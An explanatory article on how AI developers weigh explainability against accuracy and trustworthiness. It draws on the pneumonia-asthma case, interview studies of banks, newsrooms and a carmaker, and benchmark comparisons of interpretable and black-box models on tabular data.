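# Explainability and trustworthiness: how engineers trade one against the other when they build AI systems

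## What do explainability and trustworthiness mean?

Explainability is the degree to which a given person can learn why an AI system produced an output. Trustworthiness is the separate property of being accurate, robust, fair and safe enough that people would be right to rely on the system for a stated task. An explanation can give someone a reason to rely on a system, but so can years of good results. Teams that build systems for medicine, lending or welfare often believe they must give up performance to get explainability. Writers on the subject often cite one case, a set of pneumonia models from the 1990s.

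### The pneumonia models

The Cost-Effective HealthCare project set out in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project chose its model. Neural networks were the most accurate candidates. On one set of patient records, a network reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. On a second set, the network led by about 0.02. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

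The team still chose logistic regression. They had also considered a program that learns if-then rules, and from one of the datasets it had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other pneumonia patients. But it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide whom to send home.

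Since the rule learner had found this pattern, the network had surely found it too. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatics or deleting the asthma input. According to Caruana and colleagues, they held back because they worried about other patterns like it. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate pregnancy as protective, and nobody could tell by inspecting it. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative coefficient, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

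The worry seems to have been justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a modern readable model to one of the old datasets, it showed the asthma effect again, as well as lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had missed. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, lists chest pain and heart disease as patterns that the old network had probably learned without anyone knowing.

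Most of the famous accuracy gap between the neural network and logistic regression seems to come from a fault in one particular logistic regression, and rather little of it from using a model that people can read. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same comparison as 0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression, but for predicting "dire outcomes", which include severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. The readable rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's score. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that the step that selected its variables caused the drop.

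*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared the error rates of eight models on the other dataset, which covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The error rate was the share of patients predicted to survive who died. All eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

A low overall error rate can also be the wrong goal. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned the rule learner in different ways on these records. The most accurate version classified about 90% of patients correctly, but it labeled nearly everyone low-risk, and almost a tenth of those people died. The doctors wanted the death rate in the low-risk group to be about 1%. A version that met this target classified only about 45% of patients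 correctly, because it put so many survivors in the high-risk group.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to how people retell the case. The records covered only hospital patients, so every model estimated the chance of surviving with hospital care, but the doctors wanted the chance of surviving at home. The 1997 study openly assumed that a patient at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home, which doesn't hold for asthmatics. Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model with exposing the problem, but they regard changing the asthma weight as a patch on a model that estimates the wrong probability. This seems right, and the patch is arbitrary. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on editing such models, removes the asthma effect altogether, which leaves asthmatics at average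 risk, and concedes that their true risk may well be higher.

### Readable models, black boxes and added explanations

Logistic regression is a linear model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. A decision tree puts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between the layers. A language model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it generates its answers piece by piece.

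An interpretable model is one whose actual calculation a person can follow without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using such models in important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes them as models whose builders have restricted their form, for instance by allowing only a few inputs or by forcing the estimated risk to rise whenever a certain input rises. Rudin does not give one definition for all fields, because what counts as readable depends on the subject and the reader. Readability also depends on the model's size. The 2015 pneumonia model was an additive model, which sums one curve per input (plus some terms for pairs of inputs), and its 56 terms fit on a few screens. Caruana and colleagues built the same kind of model to predict hospital readmission,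 but it had more than 4,000 terms, and they showed only the six largest for each of three patients.

A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Publishing a secret formula would let people inspect it. Publishing the roughly 600 weights of the 1997 pneumonia network would help much less, because even a network that small is hard to follow.

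Developers who keep a black box can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the finished model's output produced by a separate method or by the model itself. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A language model can also write its own explanation in prose.

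An explanation added to a model can misdescribe how the model works, even when the model's predictions are accurate. Rudin gives an example from the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a linear model that uses race can closely match the scores of a system that does not use it.

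Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg set out this distinction in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. The two qualities can conflict. Suppose the pneumonia network had rated an asthmatic patient low risk, with an explanation that cited the patient's youth and lack of fever. That would have sounded sensible but might have been false. A faithful explanation would have cited the asthma, and a doctor needed to see that reason even though it would have sounded absurd. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the distinction as especially important for language models, since fluent prose can persuade a reader while hiding a spurious correlation.

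Researchers can't look up a model's true reason for an output and compare the explanation with it, so they test faithfulness indirectly. One check scrambles the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on what the model learned. Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts the view that the model's computation must run through the explanation with the view that removing the explanation must lower the model's score.

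Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, not the causes of the patterns it learned. The asthma weight shows that the model predicts a lower risk for asthmatics, but the researchers had to know from other sources that intensive care was the reason.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. The most common definition of trust in AI, according to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions when the outcome is uncertain. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's abilities. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, where users accept wrong outputs, and too little leads them to reject good advice.

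Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck, as it does when a doctor who trusts every computer uses a good one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition than matching, taken from older research on industrial automation: trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers test roughly this when they make a system better or worse and watch whether people rely on it more or less.

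A system is trustworthy only for a particular task. The pneumonia network may have been trustworthy for predicting which patients would die in hospital, but it was not trustworthy for deciding whom to send home, even though its weights were the same in both uses. The survey *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) records that some researchers treat transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness, while others ground trustworthiness in reliability. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether a system can deserve trust without being explainable.

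### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Whether a system is explainable depends on who wants the explanation, and at least four parties may want one for the same system. The developer, which in the pneumonia case was the research team, builds the system. The deployer, in that case a hospital, puts it to use. The user, such as the doctor who decides on admission, works with its output. The decision subject, in that case the patient, is the person the output is about.

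Some developers see explainability as a debugging tool. Three of the 14 practitioners interviewed for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) described it that way. Caruana and colleagues found a data problem this way when they noticed that their model's curve for heart rate had a strange shape. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database had coded every normal heart rate as zero, the same value as a missing one.

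A user wants to check the output for one case before acting on it. According to *GFGE* (2026), an expert asks whether the prediction fits what is known in the field, while a person affected by it asks why the outcome occurred and what could change it. People affected by a decision often ask because they want to contest it. A refused loan applicant needs to know which entry to dispute, and a full account of the model would probably make that entry harder to find.

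Deployers are accountable for the system, so they want explanations they can use in audits as evidence that it meets legal, ethical and business standards. Regulators and outside auditors want much the same. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists regulators as a fifth party, while *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) has a separate class of "validators", who need structured explanations that align with regulatory standards.

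*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formal documentation auditors ask for can conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want. A promise to build "an explainable system" therefore means little until the team specifies who needs to understand the system and what that person will do with the explanation.

### Trade-offs that go by the same name

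When developers say they have to give up too much for explainability, they may mean accuracy. Caruana and colleagues report that the pneumonia team had to choose between a model that predicted better and one that people could read and repair. They hold that developers must often make this choice, while Rudin calls it a myth that the choice is always necessary. Both sides can cite a later result from Caruana and colleagues, in which the additive model (AUC 0.857) beat logistic regression (0.843) and narrowly beat a random forest (0.846), an ensemble of trees that is far less readable.

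When engineers talk about giving something up for explainability, they may mean money and time rather than accuracy. Adding LIME or SHAP to a finished model doesn't change its accuracy, but the extra computation costs money. Garouani and colleagues report that the usual implementations scale badly, and that many organisations cannot produce explanations quickly enough to show them to users as they work. An explainable model can also take less work to use. One of the 1997 pneumonia models needed nine findings and ten numbers, few enough for the researchers to draft a paper version, while the neural network needed 46 findings and a computer.

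An explanation may raise users' confidence in a system without improving the system. If the pneumonia network had given a plausible reason with every score, doctors might have trusted it more and sent the same asthmatics home. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that plausible but incorrect rationales can manipulate trust. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about sorting computer-security alerts, notes that people can place too much trust in models that seem interpretable, even when the predictions are unreliable. A developer who measures success by how much users say they trust the system will count this added trust as an improvement.

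## How do development teams decide how much explainability to give up?

Few people who build or buy AI systems describe choosing a balance between explainability and accuracy. They talk more about who will question the system, which tools they already have and what they can afford. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals for 30 to 60 minutes each. They worked at banks, AI vendors, consultancies and an electronic-money company, mostly in Europe. Only two were developers, and most of the others managed projects, analysed data or ran a business.

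Evite and colleagues asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with regulation, cost and speed, and then to explain the order. They published no tally, because they used the ranking mainly to get people talking. A tally might have misled readers anyway, since one project manager put compliance first because it was "a given anyhow" and others put it low for the same reason. From the explanations, the researchers conclude that a bank won't deploy a system unless it is accurate and compliant, that cost and speed limit what is feasible, and that ease of understanding determines whether people adopt the system once they have it.

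These factors overlap more than the ranking suggests. A manager at an AI vendor said explainability was "for the regulator mostly", and a bank that treats compliance as a precondition has accepted some explainability before it ranks any factors.

### The questions a team expects

One interviewee, who certifies AI systems for financial firms, said that a system without explainability would not get approval. Two project managers at the same bank said that European banking authorities do not allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. The law may differ from their account, but this understanding of the rules settled the choice at their bank before any team began work. One of the managers considered accuracy a secondary concern and called it a solved problem because the permitted models were so stable.

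Interviewees who expected fewer questions were freer to use opaque models. A bank in Asia built a credit-scoring model on unusual inputs, such as how often customers logged in to its app or used cash machines. The interviewee who worked on it said the bank's credit card base grew by 40%. The head of an AI vendor said that regulators in a more mature market would ask how the model works, but in that region "I don't really get the questions".

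For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the LA Times and Der Spiegel. Seven of the nine personalised their recommendations. None said it used explainability algorithms for any purpose. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had got in touch about the recommender in the first year after launch. A data scientist said the team discussed explanations for readers about twice a year and remained unconvinced, because few readers would benefit and the feature would not set the company apart from its competitors.

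The reported figure of zero may be slightly too low. One product manager guessed that the organisation's engineers "probably use everything", so Kareem and colleagues may have missed some tools by talking to people who don't do the debugging.

Engineers build tools to answer newsrooms' questions, and three of the organisations had internal dashboards that showed editors what the recommender was doing. At one organisation, the recommender had paired an article about arson attacks at a synagogue with one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors objected that the link might be inappropriate. Engineers there use visualisation tools to review recommendations with the editors and catch such pairings. Editors probably got the dashboards because they can change or block a recommender, which readers mostly can't do.

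Hammann and Wouters (2025) measured a similar pattern at a German carmaker in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*. They worked with 40 cost experts, who estimate what a new car will cost while colleagues are still designing it. The experts used models rather than developing them, and most knew little about machine learning. They could choose from three models: case-based reasoning, which looks up similar past products; linear regression; and gradient boosted regression, which works like boosted trees and is the hardest to follow. On the company's data, the models' average normalised errors were 13.8, 11.0 and 8.8 respectively.

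Each expert worked through 16 versions of a task and picked a model every time. They picked linear regression in 47% of cases, case-based reasoning in 27%, and the boosted model, which was the most accurate, in only 26%. Before choosing, they had rated linear regression 6.1 out of 7 for explainability and the boosted model 2.7. Choosing linear regression over the boosted model therefore meant accepting about two points more error for much higher perceived explainability.

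Hammann and Wouters varied the task in ways they expected to make it more uncertain. After each version, the experts rated whether accuracy or explainability mattered more, on a scale from 1 (accuracy) to 10 (explainability). The average rating was 5.7. It was about 0.9 points higher when the planned car was 20% over its target cost rather than 5%, and also when the project was early in development rather than late. An unpredictable project raised it by 0.4. Estimating a whole car instead of one component had a weak effect. The researchers also expected explainability to matter more when an older version of the car existed for comparison, but the data did not support this.

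They theorize that uncertainty makes people want to probe a model, for example by changing an assumption and watching the estimate move. The experts' comments suggest that they were also thinking about upcoming meetings. One said that a 20% overrun leads to workshops where colleagues question every part. Another said that a 5% overrun raises fewer questions because the purchasing department can make up the difference. The experts also required a minimum accuracy, much like the precondition in banking. One refused to use case-based reasoning for components because an error of roughly 20% was far too large.

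Habit may explain some of the preference for simple models. Case-based reasoning resembles what the experts already did when an older version of a car existed, and the company, which also paid for the study, had little experience with machine learning. Experts who used boosted models every day might choose differently.

### What teams think explainability costs

Habiba and colleagues asked 14 practitioners, from 11 mostly German companies, what explainability has to be traded against. Nine mentioned security or privacy, seven accuracy, and six performance and resources, which covers computing time and development effort. A data scientist gave the example of a system that detects fraud in car insurance. A detailed account of why a claim looks fraudulent would help an honest customer dispute the finding, but it would also teach a fraudster what to change next time. A team in this position may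 decide to withhold an explanation even when it has a good one.

Of those who mentioned accuracy, one said "we have to scale down to make it explainable", and another said that better explainability leads to poor results. The published remarks include no measurements, and it would take tests on data to show whether readable models predict worse. But a team that is sure a readable model will predict worse has little reason to build one and check.

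The choice depends partly on which tools already exist. Data scientists who need to explain a model to technical colleagues tend to use SHAP or LIME because these tools are readily available. Habiba and colleagues found no equivalent standard method for end users, and seven of the 14 practitioners in their study complained about the lack of standard approaches. They decide case by case, which one said often means custom work. A team short of time will therefore tend to produce explanations for its own engineers and few for anyone else.

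In banks, whether an explanation takes too long depends on the kind of explanation and the stage of the project. A developer told Evite and colleagues that counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to change for a different outcome, require "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A project manager whose system was not yet handling live transactions would happily run a job overnight. Another manager thought that customer service staff, who have strict time limits, would ignore a tool that took an hour and type the answer themselves.

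Engineers at news organisations mostly said that other priorities kept them from adding explanations. Several liked the idea of explaining recommendations to readers, but they had to replace an old data infrastructure or improve a recommender first. One data science team had four people, all generalists. Teams' metrics also matter. A product manager wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform in the long run, but the team could measure and optimise only short-term clicks and plays. An explanation that slowly earned readers' trust would hardly affect those figures.

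Some news organisations avoid the problem by keeping the system simple. One shows everyone who opens an article the same list of similar articles, partly because it does not want to collect much personal data. An engineer who worked on a recommender without personalisation said this design made explainability less of a hard requirement. These teams gave up some performance, or at least some personalisation, which made their systems easier to understand as a side effect.

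### Explaining a model that is already finished

Teams often consider explainability only after they have chosen a model. Habiba and colleagues found that teams are often asked for explanations because the law requires them or because a system has performed badly, and that teams struggle to meet requests that arrive after deployment. The Asian bank with the unusual credit-scoring inputs had similar trouble when its developer showed SHAP plots to the business team, who could not follow them because "they were so used to the regression coefficients". He then translated the plots by hand into a few familiar categories, such as inputs that raise the score and inputs that lower it. An interviewee at an AI vendor uses language models to turn SHAP values into prose. This is quicker but adds another step that can go wrong, and the head of a different vendor insisted on constant manual checks.

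The most detailed account of a team at work comes from a Norwegian hospital. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team for 18 months after it had trained a model to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. They interviewed team members eight times, sat in on ten meetings and spent 73 hours observing clinicians. The study is deep but covers only five team members, three clinicians and nine infants.

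The developers had largely settled the trade-off by training and testing the model before they tried to explain it. The standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, who couldn't say what kind of explanation they would need when asked. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited to see what they would ask. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

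For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, the clinicians agreed, and nobody was curious about the prediction. For the second, it also predicted 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs, and one asked whether she could see what in the video the prediction was based on. Soon afterwards, the team watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same thing. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of the video, which they had ready by the third infant. Clinicians could use it to replay the stretches that the model had rated as risky.

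The clinicians were content with the graph and did not ask how the model worked. They and the model seriously disagreed about the eighth infant, for whom the model predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, so she replayed the video and assessed the infant's movements further. The infant did rather poorly on this assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

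The developers were surprised, because they had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked internally. In later interviews, several realised that they wanted to know this themselves. They felt responsible for getting the predictions right, and some had children. They wanted to know which patterns the model had found before they would trust it with other people's infants.

Sporsem and colleagues take the case as evidence that experts need ways to compare a prediction with their own judgment more than they need an account of the algorithm. The case supports that conclusion for these three clinicians. But the graph explains little, because it shows when the model predicted risk and not what led to the prediction. When the clinicians replayed a risky stretch and noticed a clenched fist, they supplied their own explanation, and the prediction may have been based on something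 else. The case also included only one serious disagreement, which is too few to show that the graph helps clinicians catch a wrong prediction. The fact that clinicians like the graph doesn't establish whether the model deserves trust, which is what the developers wanted to find out.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Interviews with 14, 15 or 20 people can show what reasons exist, but not reliably how common they are. If nine of 14 practitioners mention security and seven mention accuracy, another 14 might easily reverse the order. In all three interview studies, the researchers recruited through their own contacts and then those people's contacts, and the samples are heavily European. Habiba and colleagues also showed their interviewees slides about explainability just before the interviews. One person in the finance study pointed out that a factor might rank last only because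 of how the researchers presented the options.

People also tend to leave out failures. Evite and colleagues warn that their interviews may under-represent abandoned projects, including any dropped because nobody could explain the model. Interviewees describe their decisions afterwards, when they have had time to find good reasons for them. Only the Norwegian researchers watched a team while it was deciding.

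In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people recruited online to each choose a system on behalf of an organisation. They could choose a fully transparent system that was right 75% of the time, a partly transparent one that was right 85% of the time, or an opaque one that was right 95% of the time. Depending on the group, the system would diagnose an eye disease, screen job applicants, score credit applications or select offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

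Some participants read accuracy rates and others read error rates, so the same system was described as either 95% right or 5% wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system. They found no significant effect on the choice (p = 0.226), although their data don't rule out a modest effect in either direction. But participants who had read accuracy rates considered the system they chose more competent and trusted it more, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A vendor can therefore gain some trust by changing how it describes a system, without making the system more trustworthy.

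The field of use affected participants' choices, with the odds of leaning towards accuracy about 1.7 to 1.9 times as high for the medical system as for the others. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s favoured transparency in the same field, but they had seen the rule about asthma, and the participants in the experiment had no such reason to worry about what an accurate model might have learned. Even so, wording, field and whether participants had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in their choices. Participants who generally trust automated systems leaned towards accuracy, and those who enjoy exploring technology leaned towards transparency.

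The participants were members of the public making one hypothetical choice, with no budget, colleagues or regulator to consider. The experiment also used a steep trade-off, in which the most transparent system was 20 percentage points less accurate than the least transparent one. A team choosing between real models may face a much smaller gap, or none.

### Frameworks for making the choice

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, advise teams to consider their resources, the domain they work in and the risk involved. Their argument is conceptual, and it opposes both people who assume that the trade-off always exists and Rudin, who they think goes too far in dismissing it. They claim only that for some real-world tasks, making a model perform better necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice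 versa.

The domain matters because some tasks depend on patterns that people cannot easily put into words. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language processing, and simpler models still performed poorly. Neural networks did much better once they could learn features from data. Crook and colleagues infer that a simple, readable model probably can't match a neural network on such tasks, however skilled the team.

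A team's resources also affect the choice. Rudin's alternative to the black box is to repeatedly study the data, improve the inputs and refit a readable model. That takes skilled people and time, whereas deep learning replaces much of the labour with computation. A small team with a deadline might therefore choose a black box even when a readable model could have performed as well. High risk favours a readable model, at least for those who accept Rudin's view that important decisions call for one.

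All three considerations appear in the interviews, but separately. Budgets and staffing determined much of the decision in banks and newsrooms. Two practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues said that the right balance depends on the application. They would put explainability first for sensitive uses of private data, even if that made the system somewhat less accurate, and accuracy first for internet search. The interviewee who certifies financial AI systems came closest to following a framework. She sorts systems into four levels of autonomy and requires more rigorous explanations as the risk rises.

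None of the studies reports a team that weighed resources, domain and risk together, or one that built both a readable model and a black box for the same task and compared them before choosing. At the carmaker, the researchers provided that comparison. Without such a comparison, a team can't know how much accuracy, if any, it would give up for explainability.

Another proposal is to let users choose for each case. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, pair a black box with a "companion", a list of if-then rules. The user can take the black box's prediction, which is usually more accurate, or a rule's prediction, which comes with a reason. They also tested the design on more than a hundred people to see how much accuracy users would give up for the readable version. Hunsicker and colleagues recommend something similar because they found that people's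 preferences differ even within one field.

No interviewee described offering users such a switch, and organisations may have reasons to refuse it. The data scientist whose team kept rejecting explanations for readers claimed that every news site had once tried giving readers full control over their recommendations, then dropped it because it made it harder for newsrooms to promote stories they thought important.

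## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tables of data?

Researchers have compared readable models with black boxes on dozens of public datasets. For many yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will fall behind on debts, the best readable models score almost the same as the best black boxes. The readable model's typical error is a fifth to a third larger than the black box's on some numerical predictions. These results cover only tables of data, where each row is a case and each column is a named input.

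### A chart without data

Much of the dispute concerns a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, published in its call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart placed learning methods along a falling line, with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other. Other writers have copied it many times. Rudin points out that nobody generated the chart from data and that its axes have no units. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

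Cynthia Rudin argues against a general trade-off only for data with meaningful inputs, where she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and then reprocessing the data. The most accurate predictors it found were models with few inputs.

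Rudin also compares COMPAS, which predicts rearrest, with a list of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. The two are equally accurate, although COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, so a complicated model may do worse in a courthouse than it did in testing.

The best argument for a trade-off is that a flexible method can represent nearly every pattern that a readable model can, and many others, so with enough data it should be at least as accurate. A team could also use a readable model to help correct its data, then retrain a black box on the corrected data. Rudin would presumably reply that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. That is one researcher's experience, though her projects span healthcare, criminal justice,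 energy and finance.

### Why a restriction can cost nothing

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the argument about flexible methods mathematically, which also shows where it fails. They assume only that, for a given task and audience, someone can sort the models under consideration into interpretable ones and the rest, so they don't have to define interpretability. A team that insists on interpretability then searches only a subset of those models.

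A trained model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, the one a team would find with unlimited data. Estimation error is the error added by learning from a limited sample, which some models fit by chance. Every model in the interpretable subset is also in the full set, so the subset's approximation error can't be lower. But its estimation error may well be lower, because it has fewer models that can fit the sample by chance.

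Suppose the best possible black box would be wrong in 10% of cases and the best possible readable model in 12%. With little data, estimation error might add five percentage points to the black box's error rate and two to the readable model's, so the readable model would be more accurate, with 14% error against 15%. With a huge sample, estimation error would almost vanish and the black box would be more accurate by about two points. If the two best possible models were equally accurate, requiring a readable model would not reduce accuracy on a huge sample and might improve it on a small one.

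In learning theory, estimation error has a rough ceiling proportional to √(C/m), where m is the number of training cases and C is the capacity of the set of models. Capacity measures how many different patterns of answers the models can fit. With 10,000 cases, √(C/m) is 0.1 for a set with a capacity of 100 and 0.05 for a readable subset with a capacity of 25. The subset can lose this advantage when the larger set contains a nearly perfect model, because the larger set's ceiling then falls to about C/m, or 0.01 in this example.

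Even when an accurate readable model exists, a computer may be unable to find it in reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can learn such rules in that form unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. An algorithm can, however, efficiently learn an equivalent rule in the form of one long list of three-part conditions. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 possible such conditions, and few people could follow a rule that used many of them.

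The theory shows that accuracy can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the data. It assumes that the data and the two sets of models are fixed, so it doesn't cover Rudin's power-grid case, in which people read a model and then changed the data.

### Many good models for the same data

Rudin has another reason to expect that the loss will often be small, based on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and the margin is half a percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 20.5% of cases.

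The set of models that are about as accurate as the best one is often large. Whether a person repays a loan depends partly on events that no column records, such as a later illness, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and many different models make about as many. Columns also overlap, so one model can use income where another uses occupation and lose very little accuracy. The more models there are in the set, the better the chance that one of them is simple. Dziugaite and colleagues note that Semenova and Rudin have proposed a theoretical tool for identifying problems where a simpler model is also accurate.

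A large Rashomon set (the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is a reason to look for a simple model, but it may not contain one. If the outcome follows almost exactly from a complicated formula, only models that reproduce the formula will come close to the best accuracy, and all of them may be hard to read.

### How to read an additive model

The readable models that do best in recent comparisons are mostly additive models, which have the form

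g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome and b₀ is a constant starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one input into a number of points, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of inputs. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which points can be added. For a price, g can leave the number unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of yes to the chance of no. Linear regression is the case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

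To read a prediction, a person looks up each input on its curve and adds the points. For example, an invented model of loan default has a starting value of −2.0. An applicant gets +0.9 for two recent late payments, −0.4 for income, +0.1 for a short time in the current job, and +0.2 for the combination of debt and income. The total is −1.2, which corresponds to a 23% chance of default. Without the 0.9 points for late payments, the total would be −2.1 and the chance 11%. A loan officer can see exactly how much the late payments mattered because these additions are the model's whole calculation.

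The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns its curves with boosted trees. Each small tree uses only one input, and the algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, so that the trees for each input add up to a curve. It then adds terms for the pairs of inputs that improve the predictions most. Unlike ordinary boosted trees, an EBM can't represent a risk that appears only when three conditions hold together, such as low income, high debt and a new job.

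When two inputs to an additive model carry nearly the same information, the algorithm can divide their joint effect between their curves in many ways without changing the predictions much. The sum of the two curves is then reliable, but either curve alone may mislead readers about how much its input matters.

### Comparisons across many datasets

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand, who had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. Additive models have since narrowed the remaining gap. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned each model extensively, which took 68,500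 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tables of data. This means that interpretable models are not always less accurate, but they could still be less accurate on average.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) can help a team decide which readable model to try. It tests nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven for yes-or-no predictions on 79. It includes no black boxes, so its results don't measure how much accuracy a team loses by choosing a readable model over an opaque one. For predicting numbers, EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Ordinary linear models ranked near the bottom. The cost experts at the German carmaker had no additive model, such as EBM, among their three options.

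For yes-or-no predictions, EBM had a slight lead, a simple method called naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods performed about equally well. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would be most accurate from features of the dataset, such as its size and how evenly the two outcomes were split. This worked fairly well for numerical predictions but hardly at all for yes-or-no ones. A team with a yes-or-no task therefore has to try several readable models on its own data.

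Within one family of models, a more readable model can be almost as accurate. One method in the study searches for the best small decision tree instead of building a tree greedily, one split at a time. Its trees had far fewer branches than ordinary ones and were only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. Adding squares and products of inputs to a linear model improved its predictions but made the formula much longer to read.

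### What a rating gap means

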